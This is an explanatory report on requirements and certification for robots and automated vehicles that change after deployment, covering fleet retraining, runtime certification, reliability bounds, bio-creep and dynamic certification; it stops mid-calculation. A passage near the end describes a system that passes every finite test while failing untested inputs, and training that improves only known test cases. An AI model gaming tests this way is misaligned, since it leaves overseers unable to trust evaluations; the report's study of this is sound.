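# Requirements, Certification and Responsibility for Robots and Vehicles That Change After Deployment

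## How robots change after approval and what certification checks

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that acts through a physical body, such as a self-driving car, a warehouse robot, a drone or a robotic arm. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a panel of automotive and robotics specialists, defines it as AI that perceives, decides and acts through a device in the real world. The policy paper *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) also includes learning in its definition.

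Learning makes approval harder because regulators, test laboratories and makers have long approved machines on the assumption that the design won't change. Once a forklift model has passed, every forklift of that model counts as passed. But a robot that runs on learned software may change after approval. Its maker sends it new versions, its owner tunes it, and in some cases its own software keeps learning while it works. Adaptive embodied AI means any system that has a body and whose behaviour changes after deployment. Perlo and colleagues argue that current rules for robots are poorly suited to such systems, because high autonomy and continuous learning undermine the usual safety tests.

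### An invented example: the care-home robot

A care home leases a wheeled robot with two arms. It carries trays, fetches walking frames and reminds people to drink. Every month the maker retrains the robot's model on recordings from all the homes that lease one, and sends out the new version overnight. The home's manager configures which rooms the robot may enter, at what hours, and how fast it may drive in the corridor. Residents teach it too. One has shown it that her tea goes on the windowsill, because she can't reach the table from her chair.

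The robot and the home are fictional, as are all the figures attached to them below.

### What certification checks

A requirement is a statement of what a system must or must not do, precise enough for someone to check. For the care-home robot, one requirement might be "stop at least 50 centimetres short of a person standing in the corridor", which an engineer can test with a tape measure.

A sociotechnical requirement depends on people, institutions, law and setting as well as on the machine. An example is "do not enter a bedroom at night unless the resident has agreed or a nurse has called". Physical measurements can't establish whether the robot complies, because that depends partly on who records the agreement and on what the home does when a resident with dementia can no longer give one. Li and colleagues take a similar view from an engineering perspective, arguing that a capable algorithm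 does not guarantee a safe product because safety also depends on the hardware, the operating limits, the people nearby and how the organisation manages updates.

Certification is a formal finding, by the maker or an outside body, that a system meets stated requirements. For example, a laboratory might certify that version 4.2 of the robot keeps the required 50-centimetre distance. Conformity assessment is the EU product law procedure for showing that a product meets its legal requirements. The robot's maker would assemble the risk assessment and test reports for version 4.2 and, where the law requires it, submit them to an outside body.

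An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A robot's maker might claim that it is acceptably safe for carrying trays in homes with level floors, break this into smaller claims about stopping, gripping and hot liquids, and attach test results to each. Vehicle engineers usually call it a safety case. *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes the safety case of the robotaxi company Waymo. Waymo's safety framework sets out how the company handles safety day to day, and the company uses the safety case to document and challenge the claim that the framework works. Data from the road then show whether the predictions made before launch were correct.

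Makers of automated vehicles will increasingly have to produce this kind of argument. AutoTechInsight's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted a global framework for automated driving in June 2026. Under the proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a manufacturer must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, write a safety case, and monitor its vehicles after deployment. Approval therefore concerns the company's procedures as well as the car. According to the forum's session report, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group's co-chair explained that the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria.

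One-time certification, the older and simpler model, assesses a fixed version of a machine, normally before sale or first use. It assumes that the software will not change after testing and that people will use the machine for its stated purpose in roughly the expected surroundings. If one of these assumptions fails, the certificate stays the same. One proposed solution is dynamic certification, which would revise the permitted uses as evidence accumulates.

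### The ways behaviour changes

The care-home robot's behaviour can change in several ways, which differ in who starts the change, who can notice it, and how someone could restore the old behaviour.

| Change | Who starts it | Who can see it | The way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released update | The maker | The maker, in test results and version logs; the home sees a version number | Reinstall the previous version, if the maker kept it and it still works with the rest of the system |
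| Retraining on fleet data | The maker, with recordings from many homes | The maker sees the data and the scores, but cannot read the new behaviour off the model | Restore the old model; taking one home's influence out of the new model is much harder |
| In-use learning | The robot's own software | Staff, if they happen to notice; the maker, if the robot sends logs | Easy if the robot stores what it learned separately or saves snapshots, otherwise doubtful |
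| Site adaptation | The manager, staff or residents | People on site; the maker only if the robot reports its settings | Reset the settings; delete a taught habit, if the robot keeps a list of them |
| Changed setting | The home, its builders, its residents, or nobody in particular | People who work there, often without connecting it to the robot | Usually none, since the building or the routine has moved on |

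A released update is a new version that the maker tests and sends to systems already in use. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training large "teacher" models that are too big to run on a vehicle, then distilling them into smaller "student" models that keep most of the performance. The training happens at the company, and the car receives the resulting model. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) quotes Waymo as saying that it applies the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates that it used to judge the system ready in the first place, and mentions twelve acceptance criteria. This policy seems demanding, but it covers only updates considered "safety-relevant", and with a learned driving model it may be hard to say in advance which changes don't affect safety.

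Retraining on fleet data also normally reaches the robot as a released update. Engineers don't specify each change, as they would when rewriting a braking routine, because the model learns from whatever the recordings contain. Retraining can greatly improve performance. Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose models for robots, added data from its partner Weave, which ships laundry-folding robots, to the first stage of training. Repeated missed grasps per load of laundry fell by 42% and human interventions by 50%.

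In-use learning is change that a system makes to itself while operating, without a new release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* contrasts it with the usual cycle, in which developers train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. A model that keeps learning during use has no fixed version to evaluate. The paper's example is a coding assistant, but in a robot such learning also changes how the machine moves.

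Site adaptation is tuning, teaching or configuration by the organisation or person using the system. Li and colleagues see it as a selling point for small firms, which could "teach" one robot to cover for whichever worker is absent. Since October 2026 Physical Intelligence has offered a test service through which customers upload their own data, fine-tune the company's models and use them on their own robots. This changes the model itself, not only its settings, and the company that trained the original may know little about the place where the altered model is used.

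In the last row of the table, the machine itself does not change. *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, a perspective article by Ando from Panasonic's research centre in Singapore, describes a hospital delivery robot that is still inside its map but no longer in the conditions it was fit for, because the lifts are overloaded or the staff have changed their routines. Engineers of automated vehicles use the term operational design domain for the external conditions a system is built to handle. Ando widens this to a "site envelope", which varies over time and also includes workflow, network quality, permissions and the limits of what the model can recognise. He argues that a robot ready for deployment should detect when it has left the envelope, then restrict itself or hand over to a person. The article offers an argument with illustrative examples and does not measure how often robots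 leave their envelopes.

A robot causes some of the changes in its setting. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), list four reasons why the world stops matching what a system was trained for: its own actions alter its surroundings, outside conditions shift, people change what they want from it, and situations arise that training never covered. All four are easy to find in a care home. For example, residents who learn that the robot always stops may begin stepping out in front of it, and conditions in the corridor are then no longer those its maker tested.

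### What robots have learned from deployment

Two recent experiments show how much a robot's behaviour can change when it is trained on its own experience. Both involve vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A policy is the learned rule that determines a robot's movements from its observations.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, all at Physical Intelligence, trained such a model to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Their method, Recap, runs as a loop. The robot attempts the task, a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes an expert takes over by remote control to correct a mistake. A second network, the value function, then learns to predict how far each moment is from success. The scoring is plain: each time step costs one point, finishing successfully costs nothing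 more, and failure costs a large penalty. From this the researchers compute an "advantage" for each action:

advantage = rewards over the next N steps + value afterwards − value before

An action has a positive advantage if it left the robot in a better position than the value function predicted. The researchers mark each action as good if its advantage is above a threshold and bad otherwise, and they automatically mark human corrections as good. They train the policy on all the marked data, then request only "good" actions from it at run time.

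On the two hardest tasks, diverse laundry and espresso, the robot more than doubled its successful completions per hour and roughly halved its failures. It made espresso for 13 hours without a break and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. In each round, the team retrained from the original pre-trained model, using all the data gathered for the task so far, because this helped to avoid drift. Since each new version is retrained from that model rather than built on the previous version, a tester cannot check only the changes.

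The second experiment used no human expert in the later training. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) improved one shared policy using task attempts pooled from up to 96 two-armed AgiBot robots. Operators reset the table and recorded success or failure, but supplied no corrections. When a robot failed, the software took about three seconds of observations from just before the failure, searched the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments, and gave those more weight in training. The longest task was packing a phone, its case, charger, cable and manual into a box and closing the lid. Success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, over 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data. The full fleet produced 9,834 attempts in one day's run.

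In the same experiment, however, training with only eight robots left the policy worse than before on two of the five tasks, including phone packing. With 16 robots, success on phone packing was 86.7% when the fleet's policy was updated every 500 training steps, but 75.0% when it was updated every 100. Learning from deployment can evidently make a robot worse at its job, and the outcome depends on choices that users would not see. During training, robots on the same task could also be running different versions of the policy, which makes it harder to say what exactly an inspector would be inspecting.

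New versions of a robot's policy can follow one another too quickly for an outside body to examine each one before a robot uses it. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 16 AgiBot robots for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours, and sent a new policy to the fleet every 50 training steps. On long tasks such as brewing tea and mixing cocktails, the average score reached 0.91, compared with 0.68 for a policy trained on human demonstrations alone.

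Developers can at least require an updated model to pass a check before release. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a cycle in which engineers log experience, find the gaps, update the model offline, validate it and only then release it. It also recommends testing old skills alongside new ones. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes a system that adopts a new policy only after it has improved the skills it was trained for. Success on three real tasks rose from 38.3% to 50.0%. Because a check like this looks only at the trained skills, on its own it would accept a policy that had become better at packing phones but worse at pouring tea.

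### How common in-use learning is

The available evidence suggests that most products today change through released updates and that few learn while in use. In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a survey of research on human-shaped robots, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) judge that most such systems stay frozen after deployment. Behdin and colleagues find the same practice across reinforcement learning, where developers train a system, freeze it, and retrain it when performance drops. They call this "train-then-fix" and want it to end, so they had good reason to cite robots that learn in use. But their two production examples are both software: the code-completion tool Cursor Tab and the system that the ride-hailing company Lyft uses to match drivers to riders. Even Cursor Tab learns through releases, with a new model about every two hours.

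These are expert judgements and examples, not a count of products on sale. The answer also depends on what counts as learning. If storing a map of a flat counts, robot vacuum cleaners have been learning in use for years.

A technique for more ambitious learning during use already exists. In *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), Physical Intelligence keeps its large model frozen and trains a small network on the robot, with hundreds of updates per second, to adjust the large model's movements at the most delicate moment of a task. After training on fifteen minutes of robot data, gathered within two hours, the robot plugged in an Ethernet cable faster than it had under human remote control. The company presents learning during deployment only as a possibility, writing that this kind of adaptation "could even run directly during deployment". The design makes changes easier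 to reverse, since an operator could discard the small network and keep the large one. Nguyen and colleagues see a wider trend towards small, reversible modules in place of changes to a model's main weights.

### Adaptive and self-evolving systems

*Self-evolving Embodied AI* (Feng, Wang and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes adaptive systems from self-evolving ones by what changes. An adaptive system adjusts its behaviour within a given design, typically by changing the model's parameters. A self-evolving system changes the design that produces the behaviour, including how it organises its memory, which tasks it sets itself, how it models the world and its own body, the architecture of its model, and even its physical body. The paper presents this as a vision, and says that no existing system achieves the full self-evolving loop and that current work supplies only parts of it.

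Nguyen and colleagues draw the boundary differently. They describe a deployed robot by its state, which consists of its policy, perception, memory, workflow and body. In a fast loop of milliseconds to seconds, the robot acts while its state stays fixed. In a slow loop of hours to months, experience updates the state. In these terms, a one-time certificate covers a single state. An update counts as self-evolution if it comes from the robot's experience, lasts, and involves some initiative by the robot. However, they also allow for "passive" self-evolution, triggered only by outside data and control, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement for initiative.

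The labels "adaptation" and "self-evolution" are poor guides to how dangerous a change is. The maker's monthly retraining may alter every movement the care-home robot makes, yet it counts as adaptation under Feng and colleagues' scheme because only parameters change. If the robot reorganised its own memory of where residents like their tea, it would be taking a step towards self-evolution, though a mistake would do little harm. The EU Machinery Regulation uses the phrase "self-evolving behaviour" for machine behaviour developed through machine learning, but it leaves the phrase undefined, and nothing ties it to either research definition.

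## Arguments for and against one-time certification of systems that change

The argument against certifying a changing system only once has four steps:

1. A certificate covers a combination of one version of a machine, one use and one context.
2. Adaptation alters at least one of these.
3. Evidence about the old combination need not hold for the new one.
4. After the change, therefore, the certificate gives no assurance until someone shows that the old evidence still applies, or gathers new evidence.

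Suppose a laboratory has certified version 4.2 of the care-home robot for carrying trays in homes with level floors. The maker's next monthly retraining replaces it with version 4.3. A resident then teaches the robot to put tea on the windowsill, which is a new use, and the home lays thick carpet, which changes the context. These changes don't necessarily make the robot dangerous. Version 4.3 may well be safer than version 4.2, but the old test reports can't establish that.

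Nearly everyone accepts that evidence gathered before a change may not apply after it. Most of the disagreement is about how much of it still does. Making the maker start again after every update is justified only if the old evidence is worth almost nothing, which is a much stronger claim.

### Where the argument comes from

John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, developed the argument as it applies to aircraft software and other safety-critical software. *Just-in-Time Certification* (Rushby, 2007) points out that certification takes place at design time and assumes that the system is fixed and that engineers can anticipate and counter every circumstance it will face. Many systems no longer fitted that assumption, because they settled their final configuration at installation or even while running.

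Rushby proposed delaying part of the certification until a system's configuration is final, so that only one configuration has to be checked directly against the requirements. He limited the idea to automated calculations, since human judgement can't move to runtime in the same way. He thought such checks might even be more credible than those at design time, because designers have to anticipate every future state of the system, whereas a check during operation need only consider the states the system can reach from its present one.

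A year later, Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, suggested writing the safety argument as a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

In words, if assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold, then system S provably meets requirement R. For the care-home robot, R could be the 50-centimetre stopping distance, and the assumptions might include a dry floor and people who walk no faster than two metres a second. Retraining the robot changes S. If residents start stepping out in front of it, an assumption may become false. In both cases R stays the same, but the proof no longer shows that the robot meets it.

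Freezing the software version is not enough to keep a certificate valid, because unchanged software can lose its assurance too. One of Rushby's examples is a Boeing 777 whose autopilot made a series of wild manoeuvres near Perth, Australia, in August 2005. A unit supplying its flight data had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but the procedure for restarting it allowed for at most one.

Rushby wanted to keep certification before deployment. He argued that it worked well enough for accidents to be rare in the conditions engineers had anticipated, and that runtime checks should add assurance in other conditions. He conceded that software can't check every assumption. On the Boeing 777, for example, direct monitoring would not have been feasible, because it is often hard to detect which component is faulty.

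Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, applied Rushby's argument to factory robots that learn tasks from demonstrations. A forthcoming international specification for such robots called for a hazard analysis of the finished hardware, software, workplace and task before deployment. But that analysis doesn't cover a new task that a worker teaches the robot later. Eder and colleagues concluded that both the learning process and each newly learnt task need safety assurance. Even if a demonstration is safe, the robot may perform the task differently. In an earlier experiment that they cite, a robot learned to swing up a pendulum with a hand motion quite unlike its human teacher's, because its hand and grip were different.

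The philosophers David Danks and Alex John London reached a similar conclusion about self-driving cars in a 2017 article. Rea (2017), in *Model Driverless Car Regulations After Drug Approval Process, AI Ethics Experts Argue*, reported their view that existing rules were ill-equipped for such cars because regulators tested a vehicle's mechanical systems and licensed its driver separately. London and Danks restate their reasoning in a 2018 conference paper, *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*. A performance standard, such as one for brakes, presupposes a well-defined context. A driver using ordinary cruise control provides that context by judging whether the road is suitable. A self-driving car has to make this judgement itself, often in situations that nobody could list beforehand, and they doubt whether anyone can write a performance standard for that ability.

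London and Danks illustrate a changed context with a delivery truck that runs between a freight terminal and a few fixed depots. They count it as a new system for approval if the company sends the same truck, with the same software, to any address in the city. They want a fresh evaluation whenever the hardware, the software or the area of deployment changes, within a process of staged approval and later monitoring like the one for new drugs.

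### How many failure-free hours a version needs

Re-evaluating a system after every change would be easy to accept if it were quick. The time required depends on how rare the failure must be and how many machines are running.

Suppose the maker of the care-home robot wants to show that it knocks into someone less than once in 10,000 hours. Assume that collisions happen independently, at a constant average rate λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is then e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

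e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n

A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 hours of operation. A hundred robots working 20 hours a day would accumulate that in about 15 days.

With monthly releases, each version would pass this test about halfway through its life, after residents had lived with it for two weeks. If releases were weekly, no version would pass, because each would accumulate only 14,000 hours before it was replaced and the count restarted. That is enough to show only a failure rate below about 1 in 4,700 hours. A fleet of about 214 robots could finish the test within a week, so the rule would favour makers with large fleets. Faster learning makes the problem much worse. Even if a single version had run for all of the roughly 60 robot-hours in Wang and colleagues' AgiBot run without a failure, that would have shown only a rate below 1 in 20 hours.

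Good robots can also fail the test. A robot that averages one collision per 100,000 hours, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of at least one collision during the 30,000 hours. After one collision, the maker would need about 47,400 hours in total to support the same claim, which would take the hundred robots 24 days.

Counting failure-free hours doesn't work for very rare failures, even if the system never changes. Commercial aviation sets a limit of one in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic type of failure, and Rushby explains how such a figure could arise. A hundred aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about ten million hours. If ten systems can each fail catastrophically in ten ways, and none of these hundred failures should happen in the fleet's lifetime, each can have a rate of at most about one in a billion hours. Demonstrating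 that by the 3/n rule would take three billion hours, or 300 times the life of the fleet. Aircraft certification therefore has to rely mostly on design analysis, reviews and controlled development. Having to restart the count after a change matters less when the hours were never the main evidence, but learned models make design analysis difficult.

The 3/n rule also holds only if the hours resemble future use and someone notices every failure. A hundred robots with the same software in a hundred similar corridors may repeat the same easy situations. London and Danks similarly argue that a regulator learns relatively little from a car's two million accident-free miles without details of where it drove.

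### Reusing evidence from the previous version

Evidence has to be gathered afresh after each change only if everything learned from earlier versions is thrown away. Some standards come close to requiring this. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, suggest that this may be too strict, because small changes can sharply reduce reliability but rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, though less so. Other rules already rely on comparison. Under the US 510(k) process for medical devices, a new device must be substantially equivalent to one on the market, and under French railway law, a changed system must be at least as safe overall as before.

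Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what such comparisons can support. Their measure is the probability that a system fails when someone calls on it, for instance to carry one tray. Let p be the old version's failure probability, and let c be the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse. In the simplest case the assessor knows p exactly. If the new version is no worse, its failure probability is at most p. If it is worse, a cautious assessor has to allow that it might fail every time. The expected failure probability of the new version is therefore at most

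c × p + (1 − c) × 1

With p at 1 in 10,000 and c at 99%, the bound is about 1 in 99. Almost all of that comes from the 1% of doubt, despite the excellent old record.

Testing the new version improves matters quickly, because a single success rules out a system that always fails. The most pessimistic possibility left is a version that is bad, but not so bad that the tests would probably have exposed it. For n successes in a row, a formula from earlier work that Littlewood and colleagues review gives the worst case:

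[c p (1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − c) z (1 − z)ⁿ] / [c (1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − z)ⁿ]

Here z is the failure probability of that bad version, set at whatever value makes the result largest. For an old robot that fails one task in 10,000, the formula gives these worst-case expected failure probabilities for its replacement:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Before testing | After 100 tasks without failure | After 1,000 tasks without failure |
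|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 99 | 1 in 7,300 | 1 in 9,600 |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 7,200 |
| 60% | 1 in 2.5 | 1 in 480 | 1 in 3,300 |

An expected value is a less demanding standard than a 95% upper bound, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 30,000 hours. They do show that a maker with good grounds for confidence can get most of the benefit of the old record after a short test, and that the result depends heavily on c.

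Salako and colleagues discuss what could justify a high value. The new system may be identical to the old one except that engineers have removed known defects. Engineers may also have added an independent safety monitor, so that the new system should fail only where the old one would have failed too. Neither ground gives certainty, because repairs sometimes introduce new faults. The assessor's doubt should reflect how often similar changes have made similar systems worse.

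Retraining doesn't fit these grounds well, because its effects aren't confined to known defects. A fixed safety layer around the learning component would help, because evidence about the layer could remain valid after an update to the model inside it. For the model itself, the maker would need a record of how earlier updates turned out. In the AgiBot experiment, training with a small fleet made some skills worse. This is weak evidence about mature products, but it hardly supports a standing assumption of 99%.

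The method also requires the new version to do the same job in the same environment, unless the assessor can justify the claim that the new environment is no harder. The test tasks must be statistically representative of real use, and failures on successive tasks must be independent. All of these conditions are doubtful in a care home where residents adjust their habits to the robot.

Littlewood and colleagues warn against using an assessor's beliefs about an old system as the starting point for assessing a new one, even when the new one is certainly better. In an invented example, an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the old robot fails one task in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it fails one in 10. If the assessor starts with the same beliefs about the new robot, 100 successes in a row practically rule out the higher failure rate, and the expected failure probability falls to about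 1 in 10,000. But the improvement may only have reduced that higher rate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. A robot that fails one task in 100 still has a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without failing, so the expected failure probability after the same test is about 1 in 2,000, five times the first estimate.

Combining old and new evidence about learned systems remains difficult. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) list both this and certification over a system's whole life among the open research problems. They recommend that developers keep versions of both the specifications and the model, and revise them together.

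### Bio-creep

Reuse becomes less convincing as updates accumulate. If the assessor is 99% confident that each weekly update is no worse than the version before it, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all 52 updates in a year were no worse is 59%.

Many approval tests allow a new version to be slightly worse than the current one. A non-inferiority test, common in drug trials, accepts a new product if it is not worse than the current one by more than a set margin. Suppose the margin is one percentage point and a robot recognises a person in its path 95% of the time. The next version can pass at 94% and the one after that at 93%. After ten updates, the figure can be 85% even though every update passed. Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep.

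Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) studied bio-creep in diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had proposed approving a company's procedure for making changes, after which the company could release updates without further approval. This idea later became the predetermined change control plan. The three biostatisticians examined what such a procedure would have to contain. In their scheme, an update is acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and no more than a set margin worse on any other. An update can therefore pass if it gains a little on one measure and loses more on another. If the next update does the reverse, the software can end up worse on both measures than it was originally.

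Researchers simulated several policies on software that sorts patients into sick and healthy. They measured the share of sick patients it catches and the share of healthy patients it clears, each with a margin of five points.

| Policy | What it approves | Result in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Every update | Fastest when updates were improvements, with no protection otherwise |
| Reset | Updates acceptable against the latest approved version | Consistent bio-creep when proposals slowly got worse; best average performance when they alternately improved and declined |
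| Baseline | Updates acceptable against the original version | Almost as erratic as approving everything when proposals alternately improved and declined |
| Count limit | Updates acceptable against every version approved so far, with a cap on expected bad approvals | Controlled bio-creep, but slowest to adopt large improvements |
| Ratio limit | The same comparison, with more room for error after a proven improvement | Controlled bio-creep and adopted large improvements faster than the count limit |

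In the simulation of slow decline, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures swapping each time. After every pair of updates, the software was 1.25 points worse on both. Comparing each version only with the one it would replace did not reveal this decline.

The count limit keeps the expected number of bad approvals over a moving window of time below a set value, which was 0.2 over 15 rounds in the simulations. The chance of any bad approval in the window is therefore at most 20%. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version, so a slow decline counts as an error even if every step is small. Each new test uses part of the allowance for bad approvals, and the policy recovers that part once the test has passed out of the window. If the window were infinite, the allowance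 would eventually run out and later improvements would have little chance of approval. The ratio limit increases the allowance when a version proves better than the previous benchmark, so it permits occasional drops as long as the software is improving overall.

This protection reduced performance only modestly. When the software simply learned from more data, every policy that allowed updates achieved similar average performance, because a cautious policy that missed a small improvement could approve a larger one later. When each proposal was four points better on both measures than the version in use, the policy with the ratio limit ended about four points behind the one that simply compared each proposal with the latest version.

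These guarantees hold for a stable population of patients. In simulations, both limits still controlled errors when conditions changed but the ranking of the versions stayed the same. When the ranking kept changing, both performed poorly, because bad updates looked good at particular moments. Jean Feng and colleagues also restricted the analysis to software whose predictions don't affect the outcome. A robot constantly affects its surroundings, so the results can't be assumed to apply to the care home. But comparing each version only with its predecessor would have the same weakness for a robot, because the weakness comes from the approval rule. As a practical compromise, Feng and colleagues suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years, with an automatic policy between reviews. A follow-up project with Feng began in December 2020, according to the FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change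 Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*.

### Passing every test and failing beyond it

A recent mathematical result seems to undermine all these methods, which rely on finite tests. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that a changing system can pass every test at every stage and still be faulty at every stage. The proof concerns abstract computing machines with infinitely many possible inputs, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on.

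At stage t, the testers try inputs 0 to t, and the machine answers all of these correctly and every input above t wrongly. At stage 3, for example, it passes tests 0 to 3 but would fail on input 4. By stage 4, when the testers have added input 4, the machine answers it correctly but would fail from input 5 onwards. Because it passes every test at every stage, a tester who sees only its answers to the test inputs can't distinguish it from a perfect machine.

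The proof is sound, and it shows that a perfect score on a finite test set, however often the test is repeated, does not logically guarantee safety. But it matters less to one-time certification than it appears to, because a machine that never changes can also be right on every tested input and wrong elsewhere. If the machine changes, the only difference is that the fault can keep moving to untested inputs as the test set grows.

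The result also does not show how often real systems fail in this way, and Gumbau Mezquita does not suggest that such a machine is likely to arise by accident. The construction depends on knowing the tests in advance. If the machine failed in 1% of the situations that arise in real use, and testers sampled those situations at random, about 300 tests would have a 95% chance of exposing the fault, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. A tester who could read the program would find the fault immediately, though learned models are rarely that easy to read.

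The pattern is most plausible where developers repeatedly train a system against a test set they know, since training may then improve the tested cases without improving the others. Jean Feng and colleagues guard against this by judging each proposed version only on data collected after the developer has submitted it. A robot maker could do the same by testing each new version on recordings made after its training ended.

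## Dynamic certification as permission that widens or narrows with evidence

Testing each new version on fresh recordings helps a regulator decide whether to accept it, but doesn't settle where the robot may then work or what it may do there. In 2022 the engineers Georgios Bakirtzis, Steven Carr and Ufuk Topcu and the philosopher David Danks proposed dynamic certification, in which a system holds permission for a list of (use, context) pairs and the certifier revises the list as evidence accumulates. Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024) extended the proposal to embodied AI in *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*.

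The care-home robot's list might begin with a single pair of task and setting, carrying trays in the ground-floor corridor by day. After some months without trouble, the certifier might add carrying trays upstairs, and later fetching walking frames at night. If the robot started clipping door frames in dim light after an update, the certifier could remove the night-time pair and leave the others. A one-time certificate doesn't allow such partial changes, because the machine is either approved or not.

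### The base model and the stages of testing

The 2022 proposal separates design decisions, which determine how a system works and what its goals are, from deployment decisions, which determine where people may use it and for what purposes. Ordinary certification usually takes the design as given and covers only deployment, by which time changing the design has become expensive. Dynamic certification would start before anyone has written code or built hardware.

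Dynamic certification starts from a base model, a working description of the system and its surroundings. Its four parts are adapted from Jonathan Kimmelman and Alex John London's account of how new drugs move from the laboratory to the clinic.

| Part | What it describes | Example for the care-home robot |
|---|---|---|
| Modules | The system's components, mainly software, and the function of each | Detecting people, gripping, planning a route |
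| Contexts | The settings in which the system should work | Level corridors by day, with staff on the floor |
| Mappings | The behaviour that counts as success in each context | With a resident ahead, stop 50 centimetres short |
| Variations | The changes in the surroundings that the system should withstand | Wet floors, dim light, a resident who steps out suddenly |

Early-phase testing takes place in a laboratory or other controlled setting. Engineers check that the modules together produce the intended mappings, and they build a model good enough for offline testing. All four parts need at least a provisional entry at this stage, including the contexts, which developers often leave until later.

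In transitional testing, the system operates in realistic but tightly controlled conditions. For a drone, that could mean a detailed simulation connected to the real hardware, or flights over an industrial park with little public traffic. Testers aim to find the contexts in which the system fails and to learn how much its surroundings vary. They deliberately put it in difficult situations because they would learn little about its limits from a series of easy successes.

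Confirmatory testing puts the system into real use under close monitoring, with no restrictions beyond the certified pairs. It is used to measure reliability and to find cases in which the system works as designed but its users wanted something else. For example, the care-home robot might deliver every cup of tea on time but wake residents to do it, in which case the mapping is wrong even though every module has worked. Such mismatches often appear only once untrained people use the system, so monitoring has to be intensive at first and can be reduced later.

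A system can move between these stages in any direction. If confirmatory testing reveals a context that nobody had modelled, the engineers go back to the laboratory and may change any of the four parts, for example by adding a module, dropping a context or redefining success.

### The drone and the delivery robot

The 2022 proposal illustrates early-phase testing with a small mathematical model in which a drone and a wheeled robot deliver parcels in the same district. The drone may fly only while it has a wireless connection, and it lands where it is if the connection drops. The danger is that the grounded drone and the robot end up in the same place.

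The model is a gridworld, a map simplified to a grid of cells, in which each cell stands for a street intersection. The drone's designer doesn't control the robot, so the model has it move at random. The drone's side of the problem is a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe decisions under uncertainty. In each state the drone chooses an action, and chance then determines the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. In this version two of the probabilities are unknown:

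- p1 is the chance that the drone loses its connection
- p2 is the chance that a grounded drone regains it

The requirement is a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events:

φ = ¬Crash U Goal

The requirement φ is that the drone reaches its goal without crashing first. For any given p1 and p2, the program Storm computes the flight policy most likely to satisfy φ and the probability that it does. Repeating the calculation for many values shows how the chance of success depends on the quality of the radio link.

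At first the designer knows little about the link. A simple assumption is that both probabilities depend on signal strength and are equal. The model then gives a success rate of about 93% or better, whatever the shared value. The failures, at most about 7%, would be crashes and parcels that never arrive.

Setting p1 equal to p2 is generous because it ties frequent losses to quick recovery, which leaves out the most dangerous combination, a link that fails often and recovers slowly. If later tests show that the two values differ, the designer goes back to the early-phase model and computes success for each combination of values. The result might be a condition for deployment, such as p1 of at most 0.15. If a suburb met that condition but a city centre did not, the designer could fit a better radio or the city could put up more signal towers.

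Changing the context can also remove the problem. In a district with flat roofs where the drone can land safely, it can fly from roof to roof and cross only when there is no risk of a collision. It then succeeds whatever the values of p1 and p2. However, it may wait on a roof for a very long time until the robot has moved away, so battery life becomes a new unknown in the model.

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how a threshold on p1 comes about. Suppose a delivery takes ten hops, the drone loses its connection on each hop with probability p1, and a forced landing has a 5% chance of hitting the robot. The chance of completing the delivery without a collision is

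(1 − 0.05 × p1)^10

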